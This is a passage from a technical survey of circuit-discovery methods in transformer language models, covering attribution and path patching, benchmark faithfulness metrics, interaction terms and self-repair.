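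Approximation errors can change which heads are included in a circuit. Exact patching in GPT-2 ranked head 4.11 of the name circuit seventh. Attribution patching underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th, so anyone keeping only the top 20 heads would have left it out. The correction moved it up to 12th.

Correcting the estimate with the second-order term takes a forward pass and two backward passes for each component, while an exact patch takes one forward pass. For single components, measuring the effect therefore takes less compute than correcting the estimate, so the second-order term is mainly useful for showing where the error comes from.

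### Searching fewer connections

Instead of approximating each patch, a researcher can make fewer of them. The backward trace of Wang and colleagues already does this by following only the strongest senders. ACDC (Automated Circuit Discovery), which Arthur Conmy and colleagues introduced in 2023, turns the idea into an algorithm. As Brunello and colleagues describe it, ACDC works back from the output and tests one edge at a time:

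1. Take the last component that the search has not yet covered.
2. Replace one of its incoming edges with the source value and measure the change in the output.
3. If the change is below a threshold, leave the edge corrupted for the rest of the search. Otherwise, restore it.
4. When all the incoming edges are done, move to the component before, and skip any component that no longer has a connection to the output.

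The search saves runs only by skipping components, so it may still need thousands. Each test also runs on a model that earlier steps have partly corrupted, so the result can depend on the order of the tests.

*APP* (Andersen, Rudman and colleagues, 2025) removes heads before path patching begins. Its method, Accelerated Path Patching, scores each head in two ways. One score comes from a standard pruning method, based on the head's weights and activations. The other multiplies the size of the weights by the difference between the activations on the clean and corrupted prompts, which favours heads that respond to the task. The method keeps every head selected by either score, so that heads which behave alike on both prompts can still be included, and then runs automatic path patching on the selected heads.

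The first stage removed 56% of heads on average. The remaining 44% form only about 19% of the pairs, which should reduce computation about fivefold. The measured reduction ranged from 2.5-fold to 15-fold across five tasks and four models of up to 7 billion parameters. The faster search recovered between 34% and 88% of the heads that full path patching found. On the name task in GPT-2 small, it found 18 of 21, and its circuit restored 82% of the logit difference, compared with 97% for the full path patching circuit. Low overlap did not always mean a worse circuit. On a pronoun task in GPT-2 large, the faster search recovered about a third of the heads, but its 23 heads restored 80% of the logit difference, compared with 74% for the 73 heads that full path patching found. The test covers only heads, and the search cannot recover a head that the first stage removes.

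Isolating Path Effects, the whole-path technique mentioned earlier, comes from Brunello and colleagues. To replace one path a → b → c, they pass the change along it step by step:

Δa = f_a(source input) − f_a(base input)

Δb = f_b(x_b + Δa) − f_b(x_b)

Δc = f_c(x_c + Δb) − f_c(x_c)

Here f is the function a component computes and x is its normal input. The method then adds only Δc to the final residual stream. The search starts at the logits and extends a partial path backwards only if that path's effect exceeds a threshold, which avoids testing trillions of paths. This assumes that no complete path matters more than the partial path it extends. If two extensions contribute +3 and −3, the partial path scores about zero and the search misses both. On the name task in GPT-2 small, a version that removed each path's contribution found 97.5% of the components in the published circuit but only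 47.6% of its edges. In the larger Qwen-2.5, the researchers suspect the search found too few edges.

Information flow routes, a method Javier Ferrando and Elena Voita proposed in 2024, does not use patching. It runs the model once on a single prompt, treats each vector in the residual stream as a sum, and scores every contribution by how close it is to that sum. It then follows the largest contributions back from the prediction. The method needs no source prompt and works on any text. But it measures how much a component adds to the residual stream, and even a large contribution may have little effect on a later component, so an intervention is still needed to show that the edges it finds affect the answer.

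### Screening first, then checking

These methods work best together. A typical search has four steps:

1. Score every component, edge or attention weight from gradients, with the softmax recomputed for queries and keys.
2. Patch the top candidates exactly, in order of their estimated effect.
3. Use the exact results to decide which candidates to keep.
4. Patch random groups of the remaining ones to find out whether the screen missed anything large.

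Checking the top 500 edges between heads in GPT-2 small takes less than 2% of the runs of an exhaustive search. Syed and colleagues ran ACDC on the edges that survived attribution patching. On the documentation task, this recovered the known circuit better than the gradient scores alone.

Exactly patching some components can also improve the estimates for the rest. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, noticed that the errors of many components have the same sign within a single prompt. They exactly patch a representative sample of components, take the median error, and add it to every unmeasured estimate. They use the remaining exact patches on the highest-ranked components. In Gemma-2-9B, with 256 exact patches per layer, this lowered the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same time to patch only the highest-ranked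 components. The sample has to be representative. When they took the median from the highest-ranked components instead, adding it increased the error in eight of nine settings.

The time saved depends on the task. Reaching 1% error on the name task took about 16 seconds per layer with checking alone and about 2 with the combined method. On subject-verb agreement, checking alone was faster, and on facts the combined method did not reach 1% error. Both approaches found nearly all of the ten most important neurons, so a researcher who wants only those gains little from the correction.

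Step 4 checks for components that a gradient wrongly scores near zero. Kramár and colleagues patch random subsets, each containing 1% to 3% of the components. For each component, they compare the average effect of the subsets that include it with that of the subsets that don't. They use these differences to calculate an upper limit, at a chosen confidence level, on the largest effect outside the top of the ranking. The calculation assumes that the effects of the components in a subset roughly add up, so it can miss a component that matters only in combination with another.

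## Do the circuits hold up: benchmark and robustness tests of edge-level methods

A search ranks edges, and the top-ranked edges become the circuit. Researchers can judge this circuit by counting the heads or edges it shares with one they already accept. They can also replace everything outside it and measure the circuit's faithfulness, meaning how much of the model's behaviour remains.

### Why overlap and faithfulness disagree

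Overlap gives every edge the same weight, but information has to pass through edges in sequence. If a circuit is a single chain of ten edges, a copy missing one edge keeps 90% of the edges but passes on no information. Two circuits can also both be faithful while sharing few edges, like the alternative circuits for the name task described earlier.

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, built circuits of 30 to 2,000 edges for six tasks in GPT-2 small. They scored the edges with edge attribution patching (EAP), its averaged-gradient version (EAP-IG), and exact patching. On subject-verb agreement, the EAP circuits recovered none of the model's performance until they had 1,000 edges. Many heads in these circuits had no incoming edges, and removing such dead ends left nothing of the circuits with 100 and 200 edges. The other two methods avoided this by giving a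 high score to the edge from the token embeddings to the first MLP, which the task requires.

Exact patching did not always find the most faithful circuits. On the name task, its circuits soon passed a faithfulness of 0.8, while EAP and EAP-IG circuits stayed at about 0.6 when the score was the logit difference. But on the task of naming a word's category, only EAP-IG with the KL divergence reached full faithfulness, possibly because of its known tendency to omit heads that work against the right answer.

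Hanna and colleagues also ran each circuit on the other tasks. Across all task pairs, node overlap correlated with faithfulness at 0.86, but faithfulness was unpredictable for pairs with moderate overlap. The circuits for naming categories and for matching capitals to countries had an overlap of 0.58 (shared nodes divided by all nodes in either circuit). The category circuit scored 0.61 on the capitals task, where 1 would match that task's own circuit, but the capitals circuit scored only 0.2 on the category task. Overlap can't show this difference because it is the same in both directions. The category circuit was much larger, so it was more likely to contain the parts required for another task.

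### Edges against nodes on a common benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compares methods on the same prompts and metrics. Its circuit track covers four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B. The tasks are indirect object identification, arithmetic with numbers of up to two digits, multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, and school science questions. Every prompt is paired with a fixed source prompt, and the leaderboard uses a private test set.

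Larger circuits are usually more faithful, so the benchmark measures faithfulness f at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. With LD for the logit difference and k for the proportion of edges included:

f = (LD of circuit − LD with everything replaced) / (LD of full model − LD with everything replaced)

CPR = ∫ f dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f| dk

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. It favours components that help the right answer. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the average gap between the circuit and the model, so 0 is best and a circuit loses points for being either weaker or stronger than the model. These are some of the CMD scores:

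| Method | GPT-2, names | Qwen-2.5, names | Qwen-2.5, multiple choice | Llama-3.1, arithmetic | Llama-3.1, harder science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching, edges | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | – | – |
| EAP, edges | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG, edges | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| Attribution patching, nodes | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.69 |
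| The same with averaged gradients, nodes | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.67 |

EAP and EAP-IG beat their node-level counterparts on every model and task. Counting arithmetic once, EAP-IG averaged 0.07 and its node version 0.32. Part of this gap arises because the benchmark counts a node as all its outgoing edges when it measures circuit size. A head in the first layer of GPT-2 small has 409 outgoing edges, or 1.3% of the total, so a node circuit limited to 1% of edges can't include even one such head. The scores show that choosing edges gives smaller circuits for the same faithfulness, but they aren't evidence that node-level methods pick the wrong heads.

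Exact patching did best on GPT-2 small but far worse than its approximations on Qwen-2.5. Mueller and colleagues suggest this is because exact patching is so slow that they ran it on fewer examples, and because it tests edges one at a time, while the benchmark replaces thousands together. For instance, if either of two edges is enough for the task, replacing just one has no effect, so both score zero and the circuit may leave out both.

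### Newer entries and what the score rewards

Several later methods keep the EAP formula but compute its gradients differently. One is GIM, from *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025), which is designed to account for attention weights that compensate for one another. Another is RelP, which *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) tested on the benchmark and found to work well for edges.

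The leading entry in September 2026, *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026), instead trains a score for every edge. Each training step picks a random circuit size, blends the lower-ranked edges with their source values, and adjusts the scores to strengthen the right answer. The scores therefore reflect how edges work in combination. Its average CPR on the leaderboard was 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up.

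A CPR of 5.6 means that the circuits favoured the right answer, on average, more than five times as strongly as the full model did. Such circuits must leave out much of what weakens the full model's preference for that answer. They therefore describe how the model does the task poorly, even though they do the task very well themselves. CMD is the average distance from 1, so theirs would be at least 4.6, much worse than that of random edges.

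Arora and colleagues themselves criticise CPR. Faithfulness has no upper limit, so a very high value at one circuit size can hide failures at another. CPR also gives little weight to small circuits, because sizes up to 10% of the edges make up only a tenth of the axis. CMD underweights small circuits too. A method whose circuits recover nothing up to 10% of the edges and everything from 20% upward would still get a respectable CMD of 0.15. Their alternative, compactness, measures how often the circuit ranks the right answer above the source answer, averaged over sizes on a logarithmic scale.

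Edge-level circuits are easier to read when they are small, but circuits in larger models may not be. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, studied vectors that, when added to the residual stream, make a model refuse a request or stop refusing. They used EAP-IG to compare steered and unsteered runs of three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Recovering 85% of the steering effect required between 8% and 11% of the edges after the steering layer, which is 16,100 edges in Qwen 3 8B. Random circuits twice as large as the smallest faithful ones recovered less than 10% of the effect.

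The 16,100 edges were too many to inspect one by one, but the team could count where the strongest ones led. Most entered values, MLPs or the final output, and almost none entered attention queries or keys. A node-level score could not have shown this. A separate experiment supports the finding, since freezing every attention score at its unsteered value reduced steering performance by only 8.83%. The team also followed the advice to test overlap and faithfulness separately. Circuits for vectors from three training methods shared about 90% or more of their edges, and each circuit also worked with the other methods' vectors.

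### How the replacement changes the score

The published name circuit's faithfulness of 87% comes from one particular test, which replaced whole heads with averages, position by position. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, kept the circuit and varied the test:

| Change to the test | Effect on faithfulness |
|---|---|
| Replace unlisted edges instead of unlisted heads | Much higher, with a median well over 100% at the circuit's own positions |
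| Use values from single three-name prompts instead of averages | Lower, though not significantly so for edges |
| Make the replacements at every token position | Lower |
| Average over more three-name prompts | Higher |
| Use only prompts in which the repeated name comes first | Higher |
| Calculate a percentage for each prompt, then average | Much higher |

The first change matters most here. The edge test also cuts the unlisted connections between listed heads, which the original test left intact. The higher score after cutting them suggests that some of these connections work against the right answer. Miller and colleagues argue that researchers should test a circuit of edges by replacing edges, and they find it worrying that the test closest to the original hypothesis gives a median so far above 100%.

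The last change is only in whether the averaging comes before or after the division. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Averaging first gives 2.5 / 2.5, or 100%. Averaging the two percentages gives (75% + 200%) / 2, or 137.5%. When the model's own logit difference is close to zero, the percentage for that prompt becomes very large, and some prompts in the study reached tens of thousands of percent. Even without the outliers, the middle half of the prompts spread over as much as 50 percentage points, so the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

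Other circuits were just as sensitive. One circuit in Pythia-2.8B recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. If everything outside the circuit is set to average values, even a useless circuit would guess right a third of the time. When the values instead came from a prompt about another athlete, they pushed the model toward a wrong sport, and the circuit's accuracy was 0%. This result does not refute the original researchers, who only wanted to locate where the model recalls the fact. Miller and colleagues also compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two made the same choices.

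Li and Janson explain that the replacement value matters because replacing a component deletes what it carried and can also insert misleading information, which they call spoofing. To reduce spoofing, they search for the constant that does the least damage, a method they call optimal ablation. For the median component on the name task, this constant caused 11% as much damage as zeros, 33% as much as averages, and 18% as much as values from a randomly chosen prompt of the same task. Most of the damage measured with those three replacements therefore comes from the replacement itself. The gap was much smaller for values from a matched prompt with new names, with optimal ablation causing 89% as much damage.

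### Other samples and other wordings

An edge's score also depends on which prompts the researcher uses. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, patched every edge of GPT-2 small exactly, one prompt at a time. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half its mean. With EAP, it was often larger than the mean, so the approximation adds noise to a quantity that already varies.

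The team then repeated whole searches in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B and compared the resulting circuits. The Jaccard index in the table is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the model give different answers.

| What changed between searches | Jaccard index | Circuit error |
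|---|---|---|
| Random resampling of the same prompts | 0.561 | 44% |
| New prompts from the same generator | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 15% |

An index of 0.561 corresponds to two circuits of 100 edges that share 72. Surprisingly, resampling the same prompts changed the circuits more than new prompts did. Resampling with replacement leaves out about 37% of the prompts and repeats others, which adds noise. The averages also cover different tasks, since the team did not paraphrase the subject-verb prompts.

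Changing the search settings had larger effects. On the greater-than task in the instruction-tuned Llama, two versions of EAP-IG that combined scores and replaced values differently returned circuits of 10 and 28 edges that shared only three. Both circuits gave a different answer from the model on about a fifth of the prompts. Overlaps were similarly low on the name task, but they are weaker evidence. Those circuits had 3 to 12 edges and gave a different answer from the model on at least 69% of prompts, so there was little reason to expect them to be stable.

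Méloux and colleagues recommend repeating a circuit search on at least 100 resampled datasets and tentatively suggest a mean Jaccard index of 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. They acknowledge that the index treats all edges alike, so a circuit's core edges could stay the same while its peripheral edges change.

*Beyond Patching* tries to keep the search from depending on a prompt's wording. For each of 100 examples, it averages the gradients over five paraphrases. It then looks for directions that the averaged gradients share within each layer and ranks heads and MLP matrices by how much they contribute to those directions. The search needs no corrupted prompts, although the test of its ranking still uses them. In GPT-2 small, the ranking did about as well as EAP and its variants, and sometimes better among the first ten heads. Because it ranks only components, it can make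 the choice of heads for path patching more consistent but can't find the connections between them.

Some researchers compare whole maps of patching results instead of single circuits. In *Patch-Effect Graph Kernels for LLM Interpretability*, Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri (2026) patched the residual stream of GPT-2 small at each layer and position. They built graphs from the results, linking two locations when their effects rose and fell together across prompts, and trained a classifier to tell which of two kinds of corrupted prompt had produced each graph. With the identity of each link as input, the classifier was right every time. Its accuracy fell to 50.5%, chance level, when they shuffled the links.

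But a classifier that saw only the text of the prompts was also right every time, so the perfect score does not show that the graphs had captured a mechanism. The links record only correlations. To test whether they had a causal basis, the team patched pairs of locations together. Pairs with strongly correlated effects had an average influence score of 0.373, compared with 0.122 for random pairs. Correlation can therefore suggest where to look for connections, but researchers still have to test them by patching.

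### Reference circuits

Measuring overlap requires a reference circuit, and the published ones were found by patching with a particular source prompt and cut-off. Overlap scores therefore favor new methods that make similar choices and penalize those that find real components missing from the reference. The reference is also too coarse to separate good methods. The top ten heads from *Beyond Patching* and the top ten from EAP-IG all belong to the published name circuit.

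Whether an edge belongs to the "true" circuit can depend on what replaces its value, even in compiled models, which seem to offer a better reference because researchers know the algorithm in advance. Tracr is a tool that turns a short program into the weights of a tiny transformer. One Tracr model calculates the share of tokens so far that are "x". The edge from the input to the second layer's head carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same on every prompt. Replacing the edge's values with zeros destroys this information, while replacing them with values from another prompt changes nothing.

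Arthur Conmy and colleagues graded three search methods against the circuit that is correct when values are replaced with zeros, but the methods replaced them with values from other prompts. None recovered the circuit fully. Miller and colleagues corrected this mismatch and made all three methods score individual edges. Every method then scored perfectly on both compiled models they tested. The test can catch a broken implementation, but because every method passed, it can't show which would work best in a language model.

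Mueller and colleagues trained a model to carry out the name task with a known circuit. The methods differ in how well they rank this model's edges. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance, the best version of EAP-IG scored 0.81 and exact patching only 0.28. EAP scored 0.78 with average values and 0.73 with source values. On the name task in GPT-2 small, source values did better than averages, with CMD scores of 0.03 and 0.29 (lower is better). However, that faithfulness test also replaces edges with source values, which favours circuits found in the same way.

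## Mathematical analyses of what a patch can establish

Mathematical analyses of a single patch determine which quantity it measures and which explanations it can rule out, whereas benchmarks test finished circuits.

### Path-specific effects and the recanting witness

Pearl also defined the effect that a cause transmits along chosen paths only. The definition uses a modified model in which each variable receives its usual inputs along the chosen edges and, along all other edges, the values those inputs would have had under a reference condition. The path-specific effect is the change in this model's outcome when the cause moves from its reference value to a new one. Pearl found that some of these effects cannot be determined from data even in simple causal models, and left open which ones.

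Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, answered it. In their example, the AIDS drug AZT can cause pneumonia, which doctors treat with antibiotics. The drug, the pneumonia and the antibiotics all affect survival. Suppose we want to know how AZT would affect survival if patients received only the antibiotics they would have received without it. With P for pneumonia and B for antibiotics, the quantity we need is

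survival(drug, P(drug), B(P(no drug)))

This is a nested counterfactual, in which pneumonia has two values at once. Pneumonia affects survival directly as if the patient had taken AZT, and through the antibiotics as if the patient had not. Avin and colleagues call such a variable a recanting witness, meaning that it lies both on the path under study and on a second path to the outcome, which the analysis holds at its reference value.

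Their proof uses two models that agree in every experiment but differ in the path-specific effect. Relabelled to fit the drug example, they describe two populations, each with three equally common types of patient:

| Patients | Population 1, without AZT | Population 1, with AZT | Population 2, without AZT | Population 2, with AZT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First third | Pneumonia | Healthy | Pneumonia | Pneumonia |
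| Second third | Healthy | Pneumonia | Healthy | Pneumonia |
| Last third | Healthy | Pneumonia | Healthy | Healthy |

In both populations, a trial would find pneumonia in one third of the patients without AZT and two thirds of those with it. But the patients who would have pneumonia if given AZT but no antibiotics are those who are healthy without AZT and ill with it. They make up two thirds of the first population and one third of the second, and no trial can distinguish the two populations.

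Avin and colleagues proved that, without hidden common causes, experiments can determine a path-specific effect if and only if it has no recanting witness. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) restates this condition as a rule that each edge leaving the treatment may carry only one treatment value. Statisticians need further assumptions to estimate an effect that breaks the rule. For example, *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (2026) describes an approach that assumes certain variables are independent across counterfactual worlds, such as one where a patient takes a drug and one where the same patient doesn't.

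In a transformer, the residual stream creates a recanting witness for every component, because the component reads the stream and the stream also continues past it to the later layers. To isolate the effect through a component M, a researcher needs M to read the stream from one prompt while the later layers receive the rest of the stream from another.

A researcher can rerun a network and insert M's output from one run into another, but a doctor can't do the equivalent with a patient. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues note that their version of path patching computes a deterministic form of Pearl's path-specific effect. The recanting witness therefore doesn't prevent researchers from measuring the effect in a network, but the result still depends on which prompt supplies the rest of the stream.

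### The interaction inside a noising effect

Vaidyanathan and colleagues derive how much this choice matters. As before, a is the clean input, a′ the corrupted one, and Y(a, M(a′)) the score on a when M has its value from a′. They prove that

noising effect = denoising effect + INT

INT = Y(a) − Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a, M(a′)) + Y(a′)

The denoising effect, also called the pure indirect effect, is the path-specific effect through M when everything that bypasses M is held at its corrupted value. INT is the interaction between M and what bypasses it. Pearl calls the pure indirect effect the "natural indirect effect", while Vaidyanathan and colleagues use that name for the noising effect.

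Suppose the residual stream is a single number and the score is its square. The component contributes 0 on the corrupted prompt and 1 on the clean one, and its bypass contributes 0 and 2:

| Bypass | Component | Stream | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted, 0 | Corrupted, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupted, 0 | Clean, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Clean, 2 | Corrupted, 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Clean, 2 | Clean, 1 | 3 | 9 |

Denoising gives 1 − 0 = 1 and noising gives 9 − 4 = 5, so the interaction is 4. If the score instead equalled the stream's value, capped at 2, denoising would still give 1 but noising would give 0, and the interaction would be −1.

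The interaction depends on how sharply the score curves. Write δ_M for the change in the component's output between the two prompts and δ_B for the change in the bypass. H̄ is the matrix of second derivatives of the score, averaged over the region between the four runs. Then

INT = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

In the example, the second derivative of the square is 2, and 1 × 2 × 2 = 4. The interaction is zero if either the component or its bypass doesn't change, or if the score responds linearly over the whole region.

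This explains why noising and denoising rank heads almost identically when the prompts differ in one word, but differently when the corrupted prompt has random names, which change the activations much more. The rankings also differ on the greater-than task, where their correlation was 0.513 in GPT-2 small and 0.10 in GPT-2 XL.

Compiled models avoid most of the problem. The Tracr compiler gives each variable of a program its own directions in the residual stream, so the effects of different components usually just add. In 99 of 129 compiled programs, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found no interaction for any component or pair of inputs. A search method can therefore do well on compiled models without handling interactions, which are common in trained models.

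In GPT-2 small, the interaction can be larger than the effect itself. These are averages over 1,000 pairs of prompts on the name task, with random names in the corrupted prompt. Ranks run from 1 for the head that helps most to 144:

| Head | Class | Denoising effect (rank) | Interaction | Noising effect (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.575 (1) | −2.281 | 0.294 (12) |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.085 (2) | −1.558 | −0.473 (142) |
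| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 (133) | 1.236 | 1.214 (1) |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 (19) | 1.062 | 1.082 (2) |
| 4.11 | Previous token | 0.001 (62) | 0.451 | 0.451 (7) |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 (144) | 0.365 | −1.249 (144) |

Head 4.11 helps the model detect a repeated name. Restoring its output in a run without a repeated name has no effect, but corrupting it in a clean run hurts performance. Head 9.6 is a name mover, but noising makes it look like one of the three most harmful heads in the model. Wang and colleagues found the opposite when they path-patched it to the logits, also by noising. They had frozen the later heads, so those heads' responses probably account for much of the difference.

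### Attempts to remove the interaction

Ranking heads by denoising alone removes the interaction but misses much of the circuit. Nine heads in the name circuit detect the repeated name or help detect it. Noising ranks all nine among the top 26 heads, but denoising ranks only head 5.5 that high.

Closely matched prompts reduce the interaction but have a similar drawback. When the corrupted prompt only swaps the two names, the noising and denoising rankings nearly agree, but all four induction heads drop out of the top 26. Both prompts repeat a name, so most of what these heads detect is the same in each.

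Patching heads in groups adds interactions among the members. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the effect of a group is the sum of the individual effects plus one term for every subset of two or more members. For the 26 heads of the name circuit, that is more than 67 million terms. They can be large when added up:

| Heads replaced | Fall in logit difference |
|---|---|
| The 26 in the circuit | 4.75 |
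| The other 118 | 1.44 |
| All 144 | 3.68 |

Replacing every head does less damage than replacing only the circuit. The other 118 heads help the model when the circuit is intact, but when the circuit is replaced, they push the model towards the wrong name by about 1.08. A faithfulness test replaces these 118 heads and leaves the circuit intact, so its result doesn't show what they do in other conditions.

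Only a search through all combinations is certain to account for every interaction, and that is infeasible in a large model. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore suggest using the interaction as a diagnostic. A large value is a sign that a head's importance depends on the prompts or on other heads, but it does not identify which ones. Four backup heads that behave like name movers all have negative interactions, as one might expect if they could stand in for the name movers. But when the team removed the name movers, the noising effects of three of the four hardly changed. The noising effect of head 10.2, whose own interaction is small, rose from 0.05 to 0.31.

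### What follows for single edges

These experiments patched whole heads, but the algebra also applies to edges. For an edge, M is the sender's term in the receiver's input, and the bypass is everything else that differs between the clean and corrupted runs.

The interaction is zero for a direct edge to the logits if the final layer normalisation's scale is held fixed, because the logit difference is then linear in the residual stream. Noising and denoising therefore give the same score. An edge into a receiver's values has an interaction whenever the receiver's attention weights differ between the prompts, because those weights multiply the sender's contribution. This is a form of the cross term between attention and content described earlier. Edges into queries and keys have further interactions, because the attention score multiplies the query by the key and then passes through the softmax.

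Choosing smaller units doesn't solve the problem. If the component in the squared example contributes only 0.1 on the clean prompt, denoising gives 0.01 and noising gives 2.1² − 2² = 0.41. The interaction falls from 4 to 0.4, but its share of the noising effect rises from 80% to 98%, because the bypass still changes by as much as before. A researcher can measure an edge's interaction by patching it in both directions, which roughly doubles the number of runs.

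### States that single patches never reach

Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, study which explanations can fit every result of a given kind of experiment. Take two heads, A and B, with outputs s and t, each reduced to a single number. Both are 0 on the clean prompt, and B normally copies A, so t = s. Here are two rival accounts of how the score depends on them:

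first account: score = s + t

second account: score = s + t + s(t − s)

| Experiment | s | t | First account | Second account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Patch A, B responds | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Patch B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Patch A, hold B at its clean value | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Patch both | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Patching one head at a time cannot distinguish the accounts, whatever values the researcher inserts. Patching B leaves s at 0, and patching A makes t equal to s, so the extra term is always zero. The accounts differ only when A has changed and B has a value other than the one it would compute in response.

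Path patching can hold B fixed by freezing it, so it can separate these two accounts. But patching B alone and patching A with B frozen both miss the product s × t, because one factor is zero in each experiment. A researcher can detect this product by also patching A and letting B respond. If B responds linearly to A, as it does here, the three experiments together detect every interaction that multiplies only two quantities, but they still miss some that multiply three or more.

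The form of the connection also matters. In idealised cases, Kadu and colleagues prove that a linear connection can hide interactions of degree two, like the one above. If the connection passes through a normalisation, only interactions of degree five or more can stay hidden, and a softmax can't hide any polynomial interaction. More interactions can stay hidden as the number of components grows. For linear connections and formulas of up to degree three, the share of dimensions that single patches miss rises from 30.0% with two components to 71.4% with five.

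Real connections are never exactly this tidy. The team examined 185 runs in GPT-2 small, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, each using a pair of attention layers. In all of them, patching one site at a time could in principle detect every interaction of up to degree three. But in 171 runs, the hidden term would be more than ten times as large in mean square under joint patching as under single patches, or more than about three times as large in root mean square. This result measures how visible such interactions would be and does not show that the models contain them. The runs also shared prompts, and the team had inspected the data before choosing this analysis.

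When joint and single patching used the same range of values, nine runs had interactions that joint patching constrained less than single patching did. An earlier comparison seemed to show 105 such runs, but its single patches had also used values beyond those of the source prompt, which makes some polynomials very large.

### The four-point test

If patching B changes the score by 0.5, will it still change it by 0.5 after A has changed? Kadu and colleagues measure this directly. With Y(u, v) for the score when A's output is u and B's is v, and 0 for each head's clean output, they compute

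T = Y(u, v) − Y(u, 0) − Y(0, v) + Y(0, 0)

T is B's effect when A is changed minus B's effect when A is clean. In the example, with u = v = 1, T is 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0 under the first account and 2 − 0 − 1 + 0 = 1 under the second. Single patches give Y(0, v) and Y(0, 0), but Y(u, v) and Y(u, 0) require new runs.

The team applied the test to the name circuit, with four S-inhibition heads as A and the three name movers as B. In the typical run, changing the S-inhibition head altered the name mover's effect by an average of only 2.62% of its usual size, or 0.007 logits, across 256 combinations of outputs. The largest deviation in a typical run was 17.4%. A replication on 24 new prompts met the size limits the team had set in advance. A planned comparison with unrelated early heads was inconclusive because most of their values of T were too close to rounding error, so the team calls the whole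 result exploratory.

They also tried to predict T without the extra runs by fitting a cubic formula to single patches. The predictions were off by 7.45 logits, while predicting zero was off by 0.010. A formula that fits the single patches can therefore fail badly when two heads change together.

### Large interactions and a nearly additive edge

Vaidyanathan and colleagues report an interaction of −2.281 for name mover 9.9, while Kadu and colleagues find that the effects of name movers hardly depend on the S-inhibition heads. Both use a difference of four scores, but Vaidyanathan and colleagues switch everything around head 9.9 to another prompt, whereas Kadu and colleagues change only one other head. According to the curvature formula, such a small change in the surroundings makes a small interaction more likely.

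The second study also forces the name mover's output to a chosen value. S-inhibition heads act mainly by changing where the name movers attend, which changes what they output. Forcing the output blocks this route, so the test covers only how the rest of the model combines the two outputs. Kadu and colleagues say their result doesn't contradict the mechanism that Wang and colleagues found.

In the earlier example of mediation, where B = 3A and C = B, patching A, B or both lowers C by 3. The group formula of Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore gives an interaction of −3, although the network is completely linear. The four-point test instead keeps B at its clean value when A is patched alone, so C doesn't change and T is 0. The interaction of −3 shows that A works through B, while the T of 0 shows that C has no further dependence on the combination of A and B.

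### Self-repair

Some interactions arise because later components make up for the loss of an earlier one. In 2023, Tom McGrath and colleagues removed single attention layers from a 7-billion-parameter language model while it recalled facts. In response, a later attention layer often contributed more to the right answer. Late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the leading answer, also lowered it less. The model had been trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause of this compensation. Wang and colleagues had suspected that dropout might explain the backup heads in GPT-2 small.

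Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda extended the work in 2024 to single heads, several model families and ordinary text. Repair was usually incomplete and varied widely between prompts, sometimes overshooting the original effect. Part of the repair came from the final layer normalisation. For example, if removing a head reduces the norm of the residual stream from 10 to 9, the normalisation scales up every remaining contribution by 11%, even though no other component has changed.

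In the name task, Callum McDougall and colleagues traced part of the repair to the negative name movers, which lower the logit of a word when earlier heads have raised it. When the name movers are gone, these heads have less to suppress. The figures from Vaidyanathan and colleagues agree with this. Corrupting head 10.7 raises the logit difference by 1.25 in the intact model but lowers it by 0.27 after the name movers are gone.

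Because of self-repair, a head can have a large direct effect and a small total effect, and both measurements can be right. The direct effect measures what the head contributes in normal operation, and the total effect measures what the model loses when that contribution changes. Path patching to the logits excludes repair by any component it freezes, but includes repair by later MLPs and the final normalisation if these are recomputed.

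### Patched states that may never occur naturally

Every patch combines activations from two prompts, and there may be no text that produces that combination. If so, the model's response might not reflect how it normally works. Taking the replacement activations from a similar prompt instead of using noise reduces this risk, but activations that each come from real text may still form a combination that no text would produce.

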